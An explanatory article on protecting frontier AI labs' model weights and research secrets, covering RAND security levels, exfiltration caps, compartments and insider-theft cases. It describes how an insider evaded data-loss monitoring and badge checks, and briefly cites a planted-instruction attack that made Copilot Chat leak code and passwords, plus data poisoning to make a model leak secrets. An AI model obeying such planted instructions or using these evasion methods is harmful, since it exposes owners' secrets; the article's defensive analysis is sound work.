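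If the engineer finds a way to send data out, other controls may reveal the theft. The laboratory automatically monitors outgoing traffic for sudden increases in volume and unusually long connections, and staff check samples by hand. The laboratory may also leave a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has a reason to open, so that any access raises an alarm. Many of the experts considered such honeypots ineffective, however. Colleagues can also provide warning. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 per cent of those cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

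These controls make the theft much harder for one person, but a group that included the right approvers could still succeed. They also make research harder. Many popular tools for debugging models, and for studying how they work internally, read the weights directly. At SL3, researchers could use those tools only in the isolated room or after rewriting them.

SL4 would close some of the remaining routes. Changes to the reviewed software would have to wait at least 24 hours before taking effect, so an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could no longer propose and approve a change overnight, before anyone noticed. Hardware would also prevent anyone from editing the monitoring logs. Other SL4 measures are more burdensome, such as specialised chips at every external connection and a security team with the power to veto product decisions.

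### How far away is SL5?

In 2024 RAND said that no laboratory could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published the task force's draft, which concentrates on the parts of SL5 that take years to prepare. They have in mind a laboratory whose models are close to carrying out AI research by themselves. Such models would be worth more for internal research than as a product, which makes it more reasonable to cut them off from the internet.

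The laboratory would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The network could link several sites over encrypted lines, with two encryption devices in a row at each connection. The devices must come from different manufacturers so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

Within this network, only "weight enclaves" would have direct access to the protected weights. Each enclave would stay within one physical facility and run only software that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed. Engineers could not write code interactively there, although most AI researchers work that way today. Experiments that an AI model designs and runs itself would take place outside the enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges. Hardware would cap the amount of data that can leave an enclave, so even a thief who had defeated every other defence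 would need time to extract the weights.

Computers leak information through the signals they emit, so the draft calls for shielded rooms and for racks that weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, cutting their power by a factor of ten billion. Staff would enter through pairs of interlocking doors and could bring no wireless devices. Two people with the highest of the draft's five staff clearances would have to be present at all times.

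A laboratory cannot add all this quickly. The security features of an AI chip have to be in its design before manufacturing starts, so a laboratory must tell chip makers what it needs years ahead. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's own page, predicts that without a special effort SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems can automate AI research. That would be too late for the case the draft addresses.

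The need for money and government support is a further obstacle. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, estimated that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars and were unlikely to exist without US government support. Nevo suggested starting with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones from scratch.

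In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* described purpose-built SL5 facilities for the more limited purpose of running trained models. These facilities would partition the system and use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. SL5 therefore looks closer for running models than for training them, though a design still has to be built and pass testing.

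Laboratories may want to train one model across several data centres, which then have to exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft, enclaves at different sites cannot connect directly, and anything above the data cap has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training infeasible. They suggest that one delivery of drives a day might be enough for some kinds of training, but call the idea speculative. The draft also requires laboratories to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, although no known method does this reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

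### How long would a capped theft take?

The draft doesn't say how low the cap on outgoing data should be, but RAND's 2024 report gives example figures for several levels. The time a theft takes is the amount of data the thief needs divided by the rate at which it can leave:

t = S / r

A thief may not need every byte of a model's weights. A model still works fairly well when its weights are stored less precisely, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND advises laboratories to assume that the useful data amount to no more than a tenth of the full size, or 100 gigabytes for a model with 1 terabyte of weights.

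| Limit on outgoing data | Time to take all 1 TB | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, on a line carrying 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| SL3 example: 400 kilobytes an hour from a research server | 285 years | 29 years |
| SL4 example: 5 per cent of the weights' size per year | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5 example: 50 GB a month from the isolated network | 20 months | 2 months |

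The highest level, SL5, allows the fastest theft because the three levels limit different things. The SL3 figure covers only one server for researchers, and the SL4 figure covers everything that leaves a protected installation. The SL5 figure caps exports that several people have already reviewed, so a thief would have to hide stolen weights in material that those reviewers approved. The cap is also a fixed amount, so it becomes stricter as models grow. At 50 GB a month, stealing the full weights of a 10 TB model would take nearly 17 years, and stealing a tenth of them would take 20 months.

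Laboratories should work out how much total output the example figures allow before copying them. As another option for SL3, RAND suggests giving approved researchers 1 GB of output a month each, with perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 researchers colluded, or one attacker took over all their accounts, they could take out 100 GB in two months. RAND also suggests keeping the system's total output per year below 1 per cent of the weights' size. For a 1 TB model that is 10 GB, less than a single researcher's annual quota of 12 GB.

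The calculation also helps explain why the experts argued so heatedly about caps. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to it. The optimists have a good case for research, since a person can read only so much. Their case is weaker for a public service, because the SL4 cap on a 1 TB model allows about 1,600 bytes (roughly 400 tokens) of text a second, which might support only a dozen conversations at once.

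A laboratory with millions of customers would need many installations. If each had its own cap, a thief who controlled 1,000 of them could collect 100 GB in less than a day. A cap therefore protects a research enclave much better than it protects a popular product. It also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so it must be combined with physical security.

### Which level could be the minimum?

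The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, and their disagreements about SL3 were mostly over details. They disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. At the other extreme, some said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

The optimistic view is hard to reconcile with past breaches. Attackers have got into Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies, all of which had invested heavily in security. Free Press Journal reported that Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said SL3 was well below what a laboratory needs against a country like China.

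Even if the pessimists are right, a minimum standard is still worth having. The most capable states reserve top-priority operations for a few targets, so if a laboratory can withstand anything less, a state has to choose it over other targets to breach it.

SL3 is the best candidate for a common minimum today. SL2 is too low because it doesn't cover insiders and the theft described above could succeed under it. SL4 depends partly on hardware that was immature in 2024 and, as Thiergart and colleagues found, still had important gaps in 2026, so it is too high to require of every laboratory at once. If governments or customers demanded SL4 now, laboratories would probably either fail openly or interpret the rules loosely. SL3 covers insiders, doesn't need a new generation of chips, and now exists as a list of controls that an assessor can check.

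The minimum could also include SL4 measures that need little new technology, such as the 24-hour wait for changes to sensitive software and logs that nobody can edit. The remaining SL4 measures could become compulsory for the most capable models as the hardware improves, with a published timetable so that laboratories and chip makers can prepare.

One objection is that SL3 would be too expensive for small companies. A developer with 100 employees would have to grow by about a quarter just to meet the requirement for two dozen security staff. This is a good reason to apply the baseline according to what a model can do, which would exempt a start-up with a modest model. But cost does not justify exempting a small company that has trained a frontier model, because its weights are worth as much to a thief as a large company's.

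A more serious danger is that managers and politicians would take SL3 to mean "secure". A laboratory that met SL3 would still be exposed to capable states. The level also applies to model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate scale for algorithmic insights. Any certificate should therefore name the attackers and assets it covers.

The laboratories with the most capable models would also need to start on SL5 well before anyone could require it. Nevo argues that developing the tools would not in itself slow AI progress, because a laboratory could leave them unused until its models became important enough to national security. The preparation would take money and engineers' time, and some of it might prove unnecessary. But a laboratory that starts only when it needs SL5 will have to wait years for the chips and buildings.

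## Why are research secrets harder to protect than model weights?

Many controls for model weights rely on the weights being a large file. A laboratory can keep the file in a few places and limit how much data leaves them. These measures give much less protection to algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a March 2025 event at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million were just "a few lines of code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

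Under RAND's example cap of 400 kilobytes an hour on outbound data, stealing 100 gigabytes of weights would take 29 years, but stealing a 2-kilobyte training recipe, about a page of text, would take 18 seconds. A researcher who remembered the recipe could also describe it to someone in conversation.

### What makes an insight hard to guard?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard a research insight is to protect. The first is size. A tuning trick may fit into a sentence or two, while a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could memorise. The others are how many people need the insight for their work, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product.

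Secrecy cannot protect an insight for long if the product reveals it. For example, Amodei said that OpenAI was the first to develop reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and that other companies, including Anthropic, then made their own innovations.

The same insight often exists in several forms. A training recipe may be in the code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it, so a thief can get it by hacking a server, stealing a laptop or talking to one of those people. Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most language models, is simple enough that experts told RAND it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

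### How RAND studied the problem

For their July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. They also held eight interviews. The experts judged whether each attack was feasible for each class of attacker and how well defences would work. RAND combined their yes-or-no answers into five-point scores, then compared attackers with defences to find security levels that were too weak or too strong.

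A high score therefore means that many experts considered an attack feasible, but it is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed. RAND lists four panel members with expertise in security engineering and four in security leadership, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. The study is therefore probably better evidence of how secrets leak than of how much a defence would slow research.

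The report identifies 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Of these, 38 come from the earlier report and six are new. Three of the new ones are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and "shoulder surfing", or reading somebody's screen in person. Two more arise because former employees take knowledge with them and current employees can be drawn into revealing it in a friendly technical conversation. The sixth is poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

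Some of these attacks are easy. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, hired hackers succeeded in 91 per cent of their attempts to obtain sensitive information just by looking around. Others take more preparation. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device that the Americans did not find until 1952. A bug like that could record a meeting at which researchers explain how they trained a model, though it could never transmit the model's weights.

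The experts were most worried about attacks that work through people. They also judged that even amateurs could carry out several attacks, including ones that use exposed passwords, badly configured systems and information from former employees. These attacks succeed mainly because the defender makes mistakes, so a laboratory can reduce much of the risk before buying specialised equipment.

### Five levels of protection for insights

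RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, address the same five classes of attacker as its levels for model weights. Each level includes the one below it and assumes the corresponding protection for weights. A laboratory can still choose different targets for the two, such as the fourth level for weights and the second for insights. RAND lets each laboratory decide which insights deserve protection.

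| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Non-disclosure agreements that cover insights, software that detects attacks on staff computers | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need the information, exit procedures for leavers, protection for whistleblowers | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Sensitivity labels, formal compartments, monitoring of transfers between them, no personal devices | Noticeable |
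| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access to the most sensitive insights, limits on travel and remote work | Major |
| ISL5 | Isolated and shielded sites, government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly housing on site | Severe |

Compartmentalisation, dividing information so that each person sees only what their work requires, is the main principle from the second level upwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. A researcher on the data team needs to know how the saving depends on the mix of training data.

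If the company has no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and the researcher downloads it to a laptop. At ISL1 the company encrypts and logs these exchanges, but any employee can still open the recipe, and so can a thief with any employee's password. At ISL2 the researcher has to ask, and the training team's leader sends a summary of how the data mix affects the saving.

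At ISL3, software enforces the separation. The two teams' compartments have codewords, and the summary travels through a monitored channel that raises an alert because nobody has sent anything between these compartments before. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and the copy carries a hidden mark that would identify its recipient if it leaked. At ISL5, the researcher doesn't know who works in the other compartment. Two members of that compartment write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device.

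The researcher receives much the same summary at ISL2 and every level above it. The higher levels make it harder for the researcher, or a thief using the researcher's account, to obtain the rest of the recipe. A laboratory can therefore get much of the benefit by changing its habits, although ISL2 depends on managers' judgement and would not reliably stop a determined insider.

### OpenAI's shared code and research notes

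A Reuters investigation in November 2026, carried by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, described a much more open arrangement at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the company's practices said it stored most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing code, and Slack, a workplace chat service. Some employees had warned leaders about the company's security.

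OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository contained only some of its code and did not contain the model weights or other critical details of its models. Both accounts can be true, because a company can restrict access to its most important projects and still reveal a good deal through the code and notes that everyone shares.

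Two incidents at OpenAI suggest that the shared material matters. In 2023 an outsider hacked into the company and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to all staff, so those channels contained details of a leading model. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI, using an AI model made by Anthropic, broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared repository.

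Anthropic may have a similar weakness. In October 2026 Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, said it had gained access to Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic mentioned business contacts and basic account records in its description of the stolen data.

### Why disorder no longer protects secrets

NDTV reported that OpenAI's repository was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred some attackers. An intruder needed time and expertise to work out which files mattered and how they fitted together, and a long search gave the security team more chances to notice. AI agents can now sift through that much material. An agent could match a setting in the code with a chat message explaining why the researchers chose it, even if neither reveals much alone.

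The tools that laboratories give their staff create the same risk. According to a court filing, the OpenAI engineer charged in October 2026 with bugging a conference room had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. An employee can now find such documents without having to ask colleagues, who might become suspicious.

An AI assistant with wide access can show staff material they have no permission to see, and it can also give outsiders a way in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used planted instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak source code and passwords from private repositories.

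Letting an AI coding assistant read only what its user may read works if the laboratory has already set narrow permissions, but it achieves little where every engineer can open the whole repository. Under RAND's levels, a laboratory at ISL2 also reviews any use of sensitive insights to train a model, and at ISL4 developers who work with such insights may not use AI coding assistants that run on another company's computers.

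### What compartments cost

OpenAI has tried stricter compartments for some projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which relays a *Financial Times* report, describes "information tenting", under which employees could discuss a project, such as OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, only with colleagues who also had clearance for it. SiliconANGLE (2025), drawing on the same report, reported that the restrictions slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. One person recalled that "you either had everything or nothing". OpenAI later allowed more people to see the parts they needed without seeing the rest.

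Compartments delay research partly because people have to wait for permission. They can also cause duplicated work, because a team that doesn't hear about a failed experiment may repeat it. Fewer people see each method, so a mistake that would be obvious to someone on another team can go unnoticed for longer. RAND considers the ISL5 rule of one compartment per person particularly difficult for AI research, since researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

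Secrecy can also hinder safety checks. In September 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had raised concerns about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for speaking out. They disputed this and denied sharing confidential information with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns.

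A model's design is valuable to competitors, but a safety reviewer may also need to know it. When Anthropic agreed to give the evaluation group METR access similar to an employee's, it excluded model architectures because of the high risk of a leak. A laboratory could instead admit a few outside reviewers to the relevant compartment under the same rules as its staff. Korbak wanted companies to set clear rules for how employees may deal with auditors, which would help honest staff stay within them.

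Openness also helps with recruitment. The field grew out of universities, where researchers discuss their work freely. NDTV reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to keep a more open culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas. A laboratory that bans publication and conference travel may lose the people who produce the insights it wants to protect.

RAND's experts generally agreed that the danger was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified these costs in a particular organisation. Some experts in traditional cybersecurity doubted that physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against states.

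Whether a secret is worth keeping in a compartment depends on how much progress a thief would gain from it. RAND cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a stolen method that halves the computing power needed would give a thief the equivalent of eight months of ordinary progress, and one that saves 20 per cent would give 8 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 2.6 months. Suppose a compartment cuts the chance of theft over a year by 30 percentage points but slows the laboratory's research by 10 per cent, a loss of 1.2 months. The compartment prevents an expected loss of 2.4 months for the first method and 0.8 months for the second, so only the first is worth the delay.

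The figures for theft and delay are invented, and the calculation leaves out harm to the public. It also treats each secret separately, although one compartment can protect many. Even so, strict compartments make the most sense for large advances that competitors are unlikely to discover soon. But researchers may not recognize such advances until they have discussed them widely.

### The lawful leak

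Compartments cannot stop a researcher from resigning, even if they are perfectly enforced. Amodei worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, where he helped to develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left in 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. He told CFR that the group had been among the first to recognise that models improve predictably with more data and computing power. A team that included Amodei had already published that finding in January 2020, but the founders also took with them years of experience in building large models, which no paper could fully convey.

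Non-disclosure agreements are one of three main legal tools employers have for limiting leaks by departing employees. They forbid those employees to reveal confidential information but allow them to take a new job. In addition to technical controls, RAND recommends agreements that explicitly cover insights at ISL1 and a separate agreement for each compartment at ISL3. These agreements work best against the deliberate transfer of something specific, such as a document or a recipe.

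Knowledge in someone's head is harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not realise that what they know is proprietary. A researcher who remembers that a promising method failed can steer a new team away from it without mentioning the old employer's experiment. The old employer would struggle to discover this, let alone prove it in court.

A notice period delays an employee's move to a competitor. If the employee loses access to new research on the day they resign, what they know becomes less valuable while they wait. At the rate of progress RAND cites, the computing power needed for a given result falls by about 40 per cent in six months, so competitors may have caught up with part of what the employee knows. However, employees in California can usually resign without notice unless their contract says otherwise, and barring them from other work for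 a long period could conflict with the state's law on non-compete clauses.

A non-compete clause bars someone from working for a competitor for a set time after leaving a company. It would be the most effective of the three tools, because the employer doesn't have to prove that anyone revealed a secret. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, makes such clauses void in almost all employment contracts. Trade secret law still applies there, so a company can sue a former employee who takes or uses its secrets, but it generally can't block a new job just because the work might lead the person to use them.

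The ban benefits researchers, who can leave an employer whose conduct worries them, and new companies, which can hire experienced staff. Each laboratory also gains from its competitors' departures as well as losing from its own. A laboratory can divide its research into compartments to reduce what any one person can take when they leave. In a good exit procedure, it also closes accounts, recovers devices and reminds people which information remains confidential. The knowledge they still carry will spread from one laboratory to another.

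## What have insiders at AI companies done?

A researcher who changes jobs and takes only what they remember has usually broken no law, but copying files or secretly recording meetings can be illegal. US courts have recently dealt with a few such cases at AI companies. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the best documented because it went to trial. Xuechen Li, formerly of xAI, faced a civil lawsuit, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, formerly of OpenAI, is awaiting trial on a criminal charge that he denies.

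### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about Google's AI chips, the machines built around them and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Google already limited these documents to employees whose work involved them.

The dates below come from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which sets out the prosecutors' allegations. The jury later found Ding guilty of theft but did not rule on every detail.

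| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account |
| 13 June 2022 | The head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, begins emailing him about a job as its chief technology officer |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Ding stays in China and joins meetings to raise money for Rongshu |
| 2 May 2023 | The first series of uploads ends, after more than 1,000 files |
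| By 30 May 2023 | Ding founds his own Chinese company, Zhisuan |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents Zhisuan to investors at a conference in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more Google files from China, to a second personal account |
| 8 December 2023 | A Google investigator questions him about the new uploads |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing presentation, cuts off his access and finds the earlier uploads |

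Google had software that monitored and logged certain transfers of data out of its network. According to prosecutors, Ding avoided immediate detection by copying the contents of files into the notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes into PDFs and uploading the PDFs. This probably worked because monitoring software often recognises a confidential file by its label or by a match with a known document, and a new PDF made from pasted text may have neither.

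Google also compared employees' badge scans with their login locations, and its security team received an alert if someone appeared to be in two places at once. In December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China, and later told Google that Ding had asked for this. The scans made Ding look present in the badge records, but they were risky because a login from China on one of those days should have triggered the alert.

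The theft went undetected for 19 months after the first upload. Google noticed the December uploads within six days but did not then find the earlier ones. Ding told the investigator that he had wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He then signed a statement saying he had deleted every copy. A colleague scanned Ding's badge in California the same day.

Three weeks later Google discovered that Ding had appeared in Beijing as the chief executive of another company. Google searched his past network activity only after this discovery, and found the uploads in its logs. A full search on 8 December would have exposed the theft before Ding resigned or booked his one-way flight to Beijing, but it would not have prevented the loss, because the files had been in his personal account for months. To prevent it, Google would have had to block all document uploads from work laptops to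 personal accounts. Two-person authorisation would have helped little, because engineers need to read design documents every day.

On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Only the espionage counts required a link to a foreign state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme and to a company memo about selling services to state bodies. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that Ding had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*.

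In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out former Google engineer Ding's economic espionage convictions and upheld the others. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. He wrote that the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", in an order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

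Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The espionage ruling matters less to a security team than it did to Ding and the prosecutors, because the files had left Google regardless of who was meant to benefit.

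### Xuechen Li at xAI

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued Li in a California federal court in August 2025. Li was an engineer who had worked on the company's chatbot, Grok, and had accepted a job at OpenAI. According to xAI's complaint, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage in late July, a few days before he resigned, and tried to hide this by renaming files and deleting his browser history. xAI said that it discovered the copying less than three weeks later, when it reviewed the logs of its security software.

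In September 2025 the judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor. Such an order protects the company while the case proceeds, without deciding whether the accusation is true. Although non-compete clauses are void in California, the order shows that an employer there can sometimes restrict a former employee's new job if it can identify specific files it says the employee took.

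If xAI's account is right, an exit procedure that starts when someone resigns would have come too late to stop Li from copying files. Blocking copies to personal storage would have worked better. So would reviewing each departing employee's file transfers from the weeks before they resigned, which xAI could have done on the day Li resigned.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked as an engineering lead. Prosecutors say he was not authorized to enter an executive conference room in San Francisco or join meetings there, which often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. But his job put him in the same building and gave him access to the company's internal tools.

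The FBI arrested a Saudi national for allegedly installing a hidden audio recorder at OpenAI. He allegedly used what the complaint calls a "productivity tool" to ask about meeting rooms, calendars, where senior leaders were and meetings with outside partners. He also allegedly searched for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Someone used a chatbot account in his wife's name, which investigators linked to his own, to ask how to build a continuous audio recorder, listen to it live and encrypt its memory card. The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI* gives these details from the FBI's announcement.

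Prosecutors say that around 28 September 2026 Alfozan plugged a recorder into a USB port behind the room's television and hid it in toilet paper. OpenAI staff found it two days later. The company said it used its own AI models to work out what the device was and which employee had planted it. Prosecutors say Alfozan returned to the room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left elsewhere in the building and found his wallet, his ID and a similar recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

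That one device stayed hidden for two days, but the recording may have gone on for much longer. In a filing of 23 November, prosecutors said that Alfozan's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September. They said he had sorted the files by date, renamed them by topic, made AI transcripts of some, and apparently uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox, a file-sharing service. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reported that many of these conversations involved what prosecutors think may be trade secrets. Automatic transcription makes such a collection far more useful, because nobody has to listen to hundreds of recordings to find the valuable ones.

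OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Controls on copying weights would not have applied to a recorder in a meeting room. A door that opened only for authorised staff or a television with disabled USB ports would have been a cheap obstacle. Searching rooms also helps, but if staff search once a month, as RAND's SL3 benchmark suggests, a device planted at a random time will record for about 15 days on average before they find it. OpenAI could also have stopped its internal tool from showing executives' calendars and locations to staff who didn't need them.

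### Was Alfozan working for Saudi Arabia?

The indictment of 27 October accuses him of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. According to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), it does not charge him with theft of trade secrets or economic espionage.

Prosecutors have described Alfozan's Saudi contacts at length in arguing that he should stay in custody. According to one filing, a member of the Saudi royal family exchanged WhatsApp messages with him throughout 2025 and 2026 and repeatedly tried to recruit him to a Saudi AI initiative. When the royal wrote in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did, Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors took as full agreement. He also said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested, according to Hindustan Times' *Arrested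 OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* (2026). The filing does not allege that the royal told him to plant the recorder or steal anything, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI case defendant's contacts with Saudi prince* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer wrote in a November filing that Alfozan "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had given investigators access to his phone. An earlier lawyer said that his planned move to Saudi Arabia had to do with family and immigration.

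The government's position has been unclear. In mid-November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On 24 November one of them said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. These statements can both be true, because having such material does not prove theft, which also requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner. At that hearing Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" at this point, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

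Chhabria, who presided over Ding's trial, is also the judge in this case. He set the trial for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*), though the defence plans to ask for a delay. The account of the recordings and messages comes from the prosecution, and the defence has not yet challenged it before a jury.

### What staff are told

Google had warned Ding in several ways. Before he started, he signed an agreement not to keep confidential documents after leaving or do outside work that conflicted with Google's business. He signed a code of conduct on his second day. Google trained all new staff to protect its secrets, repeated the training periodically, and often gave extra training to people on sensitive projects. It told employees to report when they worked from abroad, and it automatically limited network access for those travelling to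 countries such as China, North Korea and Iran.

None of this stopped Ding, who had decided to break the rules, but it made it hard for him to claim ignorance, which helps an employer in court. Warnings may do more good with an insider's colleagues. The employee who scanned Ding's badge knew Ding was trying to hide that he was abroad. If that employee had refused and told the security team, Google might have learned of the deception while Ding was still in China.

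The approaches in these cases also looked little like a spy asking for secrets. Rongshu offered Ding a senior post at about $14,800 a month plus stock, and the Saudi royal, according to prosecutors, offered Alfozan a part in a national project. Experienced AI engineers often receive job offers, and most are proper, so a warning about "suspicious contacts" will miss many of the approaches that matter. It would be more useful to tell staff which requests turn an ordinary offer into a problem, such as a request to bring documents, to start work secretly for the new employer, or to stay in the old job for a while and report on it. Staff also need to know that they can report an approach without harming their careers.

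### How much can so few cases show?

The public knows about these cases because the companies noticed something and reported it to the authorities or sued. A company may prefer to deal with a theft quietly, since publicity alarms customers and investors and a trial can expose more of its secrets. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI only when journalists reported it the following year.

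Known cases also tend to involve people who made mistakes. Ding presented his company at an investor conference, which led Google to the 1,000 files. Alfozan allegedly left a recorder in a bag with his own ID. An employee who passed documents to an intelligence service, founded no company and stayed in the job would have left investigators much less evidence.

No court has found that an employee stole the weights of a frontier model. Ding's files described chips and data-centre software, and the evidence against Alfozan concerns conversations and a photographed document. The leaked Meta and Mistral models that RAND counted came from copies the companies had already shared with outsiders.

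How reassuring this is depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent estimate that an insider has already stolen a frontier model's weights. If nine out of ten such thefts would have become public by now, the absence of a known case should reduce the estimate to about 2 per cent. If only three in ten would have, it should fall only to about 15 per cent:

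0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15

These figures are invented, but the lower discovery rate seems more realistic for a careful insider. Google had logs, analysts and automated alerts, yet it took 19 months to find the first uploads. A company is more likely to notice a theft of model weights because the files are so large, but it might not disclose the theft.

The same gaps make it impossible to say that insider theft is common, or that foreign employees are more likely to commit it. Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi, but FBI director Kash Patel described protecting American AI as one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Investigators will therefore probably look harder at a suspect with foreign ties than at an American who takes files to a local competitor, whose case may end in a private settlement.

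## How would an insider threat programme work in an AI laboratory?

An insider threat programme is an organisation's standing arrangement for preventing, detecting and handling harm by its own people. Much of its job is getting information, such as company logs, to someone with the time and authority to act on it. Google's logs had recorded an employee's copying, but no one read them until later, and xAI says the same happened there.

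NIST's one-sentence control on insider threats, PM-12, calls for a programme that includes an incident team drawn from several disciplines. A 2011 executive order made such programmes compulsory for US agencies with access to classified information, and NIST considers the same standards useful for protecting other sensitive material. According to NIST's notes on the control, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, those agencies must have a senior official in charge, a written policy and plan, monitoring of work computers, staff training and regular self-assessments.

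The team needs several disciplines because the signs of trouble are scattered across departments. The personnel department may know that an engineer was passed over for promotion, the IT department that the same engineer downloaded an unusual number of files, and the guards that the engineer came in at three in the morning. Each fact is unremarkable alone. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 incidents collected at Carnegie Mellon University, all of which ended in a conviction or a finding of liability. It suggests that every department contribute information but that only a small core team see it all, since a leaked suspicion can ruin an innocent person's career.

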